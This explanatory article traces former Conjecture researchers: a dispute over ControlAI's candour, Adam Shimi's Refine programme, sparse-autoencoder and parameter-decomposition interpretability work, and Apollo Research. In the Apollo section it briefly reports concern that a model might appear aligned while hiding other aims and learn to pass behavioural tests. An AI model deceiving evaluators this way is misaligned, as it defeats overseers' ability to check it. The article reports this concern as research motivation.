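In a LessWrong comment, a critic, apparently Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, called ControlAI's leadership "quite consistently deceptive" and accused it of strategically conflating extinction risk with other issues. Miotti quoted the comment in his reply. In another reply, he complained that Habryka had made vague accusations against ControlAI for years, and he asked for specific examples with sources.

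Miotti answered the charge by listing times when he, Leahy and Alfour had spoken publicly about extinction, starting with Leahy's address at the House of Lords in September 2023. He added that the danger appears on ControlAI's homepage and that the campaign statements its supporters sign mention it explicitly.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the leaders hid their views, but a weaker answer to the charge of conflation, because a group can be open about extinction risk and still recruit people through a more popular issue. ControlAI's deepfake campaign ran at some point between October 2023 and mid-2024, and Miotti's list has no entries between October 2023 and October 2024. He offered the list only as a few examples, so the gap is weak evidence, but the group's public agenda was more mixed in that period.

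Miotti and his co-authors say the deepfake campaign was sincere and that they still think deepfakes need legislation. Working on two problems is not deceptive, so to prove the stronger charge, Habryka would need evidence, such as internal messages, that the leaders used deepfakes as a pretext for restrictions they wanted for another reason.

The charge does not fit the later campaign well. Miotti and his colleagues now write that a vague dislike of AI can harm their cause, and they count it as a failure when staff promote issues such as job losses or autonomous weapons. ControlAI also refuses to support moratoriums on data centres, a popular cause that could have brought it allies.

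## What did Adam Shimi and other former staff do next?

Adam Shimi also moved from Conjecture to ControlAI, whose team page listed him as a policy researcher in May 2026. There seems to be no record of him founding or leading an organisation since he left Conjecture. Lee Sharkey, a former colleague of his at Conjecture, co-founded Apollo Research in 2023 to test whether AI models deceive the people overseeing them. Dan Braun, also formerly of Conjecture, joined Apollo's founding team as lead engineer.

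### Refine

Shimi joined Conjecture when it launched and led its epistemology team, which studied why alignment is hard and how researchers should go about it. He thought the field had too few approaches. Newcomers to conceptual research, which relies more on ideas and arguments than on experiments, struggled to get started, and the available mentors mostly steered them towards existing lines of work.

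Shimi set up Refine to produce researchers with their own research agendas. The charitable Long-Term Future Fund paid for it and Conjecture hosted it. Its only cohort, of five people, ran from August to October 2022. In *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi wrote that he had looked for "relentlessly resourceful thinkers with unorthodox shapes of minds".

The participants spent their first week on reading, discussion and exercises about how science progresses. They then wrote up their ideas, and Shimi gave them feedback. They posted around 25 pieces on the Alignment Forum. Several established researchers told Shimi that participants had come to understand the alignment problem deeply.

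Shimi still scored the programme at zero out of five, because no participant developed a radically new agenda. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were close to established approaches. A third was still working out an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth felt unready to work on alignment directly. All five said in an exit survey that they would highly recommend the programme.

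Shimi blamed much of the result on his own choices. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants were alike in many ways, and he had no chance of finding, say, a linguist or a sociologist. He thought he should have selected harder for people who wanted to start on conceptual alignment immediately, could handle the strain of independent work, had their own ideas, and changed their minds when they were wrong. Each participant needed to improve on at least one of these. He also thought he had spent too little time early on making them survey the field and find flaws in existing theories.

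The score is a harsh measure, as one later commenter argued, because even a very good programme would rarely produce a new research direction. If such a programme succeeded with one participant in ten, a cohort of five would still have no successes about 59% of the time. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that the idea was bad. Shimi's point about recruitment is better evidence of a flaw, because he could see who had applied.

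Shimi had also come to doubt the goal of training people to find new approaches, because it leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. That might make sense if there were decades to spare, or for someone without a plan. He thought time was short and that his epistemology team had a promising plan, so he decided to work on that and run no more cohorts.

Other programmes were filling part of the gap, mainly SERI MATS, now called MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Shimi admitted that MATS was unlikely to reach the unusual people he had wanted for Refine. Conjecture still supported training in mid-2023, when, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, it was the fiscal sponsor (the legal and financial home) of MATS in London and of another training programme, ARENA.

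### Shimi's departure and his writing on method

Shimi doesn't seem to have said publicly when or why he left Conjecture. In November 2022 he expected to stay and work on epistemology. In June 2023, Conjecture's critics wrote that he was pursuing different projects, which could have meant projects inside the company. He had joined ControlAI by May 2026.

On his Substack, For Methods, Shimi continues to write about how research works. The name is a reply to *Against Method*, the 1975 book in which the philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that science has no general method. Shimi agrees that no simple recipe covers all of science, but thinks there could still be a theory of why particular methods work.

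His own attempt at one, in *A Methodologist's Apology*, starts from a puzzle he found in the work of the philosopher Mark Wilson. Most real problems involve far too many variables for anyone to calculate, yet people solve many of them. Shimi argues that successful methods exploit regularities in the world that allow shortcuts. Cooks can usually ignore exact quantities because most dishes taste good across a wide range of proportions, but baking lacks that regularity, so bakers can't. The same idea might explain why brilliant physicists so often fail when they turn to social science or AI alignment, where the regularities their methods depend on may be missing.

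People who don't know why a method works can also lose it. The Royal Navy nearly eliminated scurvy with lemon juice, but the disease came back after it switched to limes, because nobody knew that the active ingredient was vitamin C. Shimi wants to explain why methods in general work, the way vitamin C explains why lemon juice did. He says he is far from a full theory and does not work on it full-time.

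This is much the same question his team at Conjecture worked on, though he has dropped the incubator and his paid job is now in policy. In the same essay he writes that alignment "has made next to no progress in ten years". Shimi does not give this as his reason for joining ControlAI, though anyone who believes it has an obvious reason to help stop the development of superintelligence instead of working on alignment.

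### The sparse-autoencoder work

Lee Sharkey was a research engineer at Conjecture, according to his MATS profile. In December 2022 he, Braun and their colleague Beren Millidge published one of Conjecture's most influential results.

They were working on superposition, the apparent ability of a neural network to represent more features, such as "this text is in French", than it has room for. A layer with 256 numbers could give each of 256 features its own number. But only a few features matter for any one piece of text, so the network can store many more by letting them overlap. This overlap would explain polysemanticity, the problem that Conjecture's polytope work had tried to get around.

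A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the features again. It takes the layer's activity, a list of numbers *x*, and converts it into a longer list of coefficients *c*, most of which should be zero. Each coefficient says how strongly to apply one entry from a learned "dictionary" of directions, and adding up those entries gives a reconstruction *x̂*. In its standard form, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α Σ|*cᵢ*|

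The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total size of the coefficients and so pushes the autoencoder to use few dictionary entries at a time. The number α sets the balance between the two terms: if it is too low, the autoencoder mixes many entries that mean nothing individually, and if it is too high, the autoencoder uses no entries.

In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) tested whether this recovers real features by making artificial data from features they already knew. The data had twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to appear together. After training, they matched each true feature with the most similar dictionary entry and averaged the similarities.

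With a suitable penalty, the autoencoder recovered almost all the true features. This slightly surprised the researchers, since the training objective doesn't directly reward finding them. The penalty could vary by almost a factor of ten, and the dictionary could be up to eight times larger than necessary. They also found that an autoencoder with too low a penalty could reconstruct the data well while getting the features wrong, so low reconstruction error alone is weak evidence that the features are right.

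That is a problem for real networks, where nobody knows the true features, so the team proposed three indirect checks. It looked for dictionary entries that never activated, a range of penalties over which the error stayed flat, and agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. On the artificial data, all three checks gave roughly the right settings. On a small six-layer language model, the results looked so different that the team couldn't tell whether it had found real features.

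The same three researchers continued this work in early 2023, according to their slides, *Minor sparse coding update*. That June, a separate group reproduced the result on artificial data. The group wrote in *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) that the newer work showed promise, at least for extremely small models, and shared its own code because Conjecture's was proprietary. A researcher at Anthropic had also replicated the result. Later in 2023, a team supervised by Sharkey and another at Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to language models with much more success.

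Sharkey later guessed that the report had sped up this line of interpretability research by 0.1 to 4 months. He also thought it partly vindicated Conjecture's policy of publishing quick, rough results, which critics had attacked. He was judging his own work, but the replications make it credible that other researchers built on it.

The founders had dismissed most of Conjecture's research only a month before the report came out. The report's influence shows that they gave up on their interpretability team early, though it doesn't settle whether they were wrong. They wanted progress on alignment, and a method can become popular among researchers without making AI safer.

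Sharkey himself soon listed serious faults in sparse autoencoders. They tend to split features too finely, they don't explain how features interact, and they work poorly on attention layers (the parts of a language model that move information between words). The penalty also makes the coefficients too small. A reader of Sharkey's review gave an example in which the correct value is 2 but the autoencoder has to minimise (*x* − 2)² + *x*, so its best answer is 1.5.

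Sharkey also regretted publishing the report's estimate that a model with 256 dimensions might hold more than 100,000 features. If so, extracting a large model's features might cost more than training it. Many readers took this more seriously than the evidence justified, despite the report's heavy caveats.

### Apollo Research

Sharkey and Braun probably left Conjecture in the first five months of 2023. Their December 2022 report on sparse autoencoders was Conjecture work, and both appear on the starting team in Apollo Research's launch announcement of May 2023. Conjecture's critics wrote that many interpretability researchers, including Sharkey, left after the company turned to cognitive emulation. This is a likely reason, since interpretability research was an awkward fit at a company that no longer put its hopes in it, but neither man seems to have confirmed it.

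Their reasons for starting Apollo are better documented. The founding team thought a model seeming aligned while hiding other aims was a crucial step in many routes to catastrophe. They expected capable enough models to learn to pass any test of outward behaviour, so they wanted to examine what happens inside a model as well. But they didn't think interpretability was ready for the most advanced models, and they split the organisation between interpretability research and behavioural tests, hoping to combine the two later.

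Sharkey and Braun continued their research on superposition, which was part of Apollo's first agenda. Apollo also planned to control which findings it published, much as Conjecture did under its infohazard policy. But they left behind Conjecture's work on cognitive emulation. Apollo wanted to inspect the models that other companies were building rather than build a safer kind itself.

Apollo also worried that selling audits or safety tools might give it the wrong incentives, and said it would ideally live on philanthropic or public money. It began under the fiscal sponsorship of the research charity Rethink Priorities and estimated that it needed another $1.4 million for its first year. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, recommended a grant of $1,535,480, according to its grant record, *Apollo Research*.

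Less than three years later, in January 2026, Apollo moved closer to what Conjecture had tried. It announced in *Apollo Research is becoming a PBC* that it would become a public benefit corporation, which can make a profit but has a stated public purpose. Apollo had found a growing market for its safety research and testing, and was setting up a separate team to sell products, starting with a tool to monitor AI agents. It also introduced governance rules meant to keep it to its mission. Sharkey and Braun had left Apollo by then.

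Millidge was only briefly part of Apollo. The launch announcement listed him just below the chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn. Apollo later crossed out his name and added that he had left on good terms to pursue a different opportunity, without saying what it was.

### From activity to parameters

Sharkey took a different approach at Apollo after his group noticed both conceptual and practical problems with sparse autoencoders, he said in Daniel Filan's podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025). His colleague Lucius Bushnaq had meanwhile been thinking about another way to take networks apart. They combined their ideas and began to break up a network's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, instead of its activity. Sharkey wanted to understand the network's computation, and he reasoned that activity is the result of it.

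Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues published the first version of the method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* in January 2025, while still at Apollo. The method treats all the network's parameters as one long vector and looks for components that add up to it. Each input should need as few components as possible, and each component should be simple. Without the simplicity requirement, a single component containing the whole network would meet the other requirements.

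In each training step, the researchers run the network, estimate how much each component affected the output, and keep the most important ones. They run the network again with only those, then adjust the components so that the second output matches the original. They measure a component's simplicity by the rank of its matrices. A rank-one matrix is the simplest kind that does anything, since it responds to one pattern in its input and produces one pattern in its output.

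Filan asked whether this assumes that every network has one true set of parts. Sharkey hadn't made up his mind. Someone who designs a toy network knows how it is meant to work, but for an ordinary network the best decomposition may just be the shortest adequate explanation. A short explanation that leaves out a rarely used mechanism could miss the behaviour a safety auditor is looking for.

The first version was also slow and sensitive to its settings. By June 2025 Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey had moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company, where they developed a method that needs less compute. The method, described in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), tests whether components are really unnecessary for an input by removing random combinations of them, wholly or partly, and checking whether the output stays the same.

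Random tests can miss the one combination of removals that breaks the network, so the team's next method, published in spring 2026, searches for the most damaging removals and trains the components so that the network still works after them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* to split a small language model into components, the first time this line of work had done so for a whole language model.

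The results address several of Sharkey's old complaints about sparse autoencoders. The new method breaks up attention layers and finds computations spread across several attention heads, the parallel units inside such a layer. It split features less than transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and also work on a network's activity, and its parts were about as easy to interpret. The researchers could also trace how the parts interact when the model produces a gendered pronoun or closes a bracket. As a demonstration, they edited the parameters by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

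Sharkey is now a principal investigator at Goodfire, and Braun was still there when they published this work. They have spent more than three years on the problem that Conjecture dropped. The largest model they have decomposed has four layers and 67 million parameters, while Conjecture's founders hoped in 2022 for methods that would work on models with billions of parameters.
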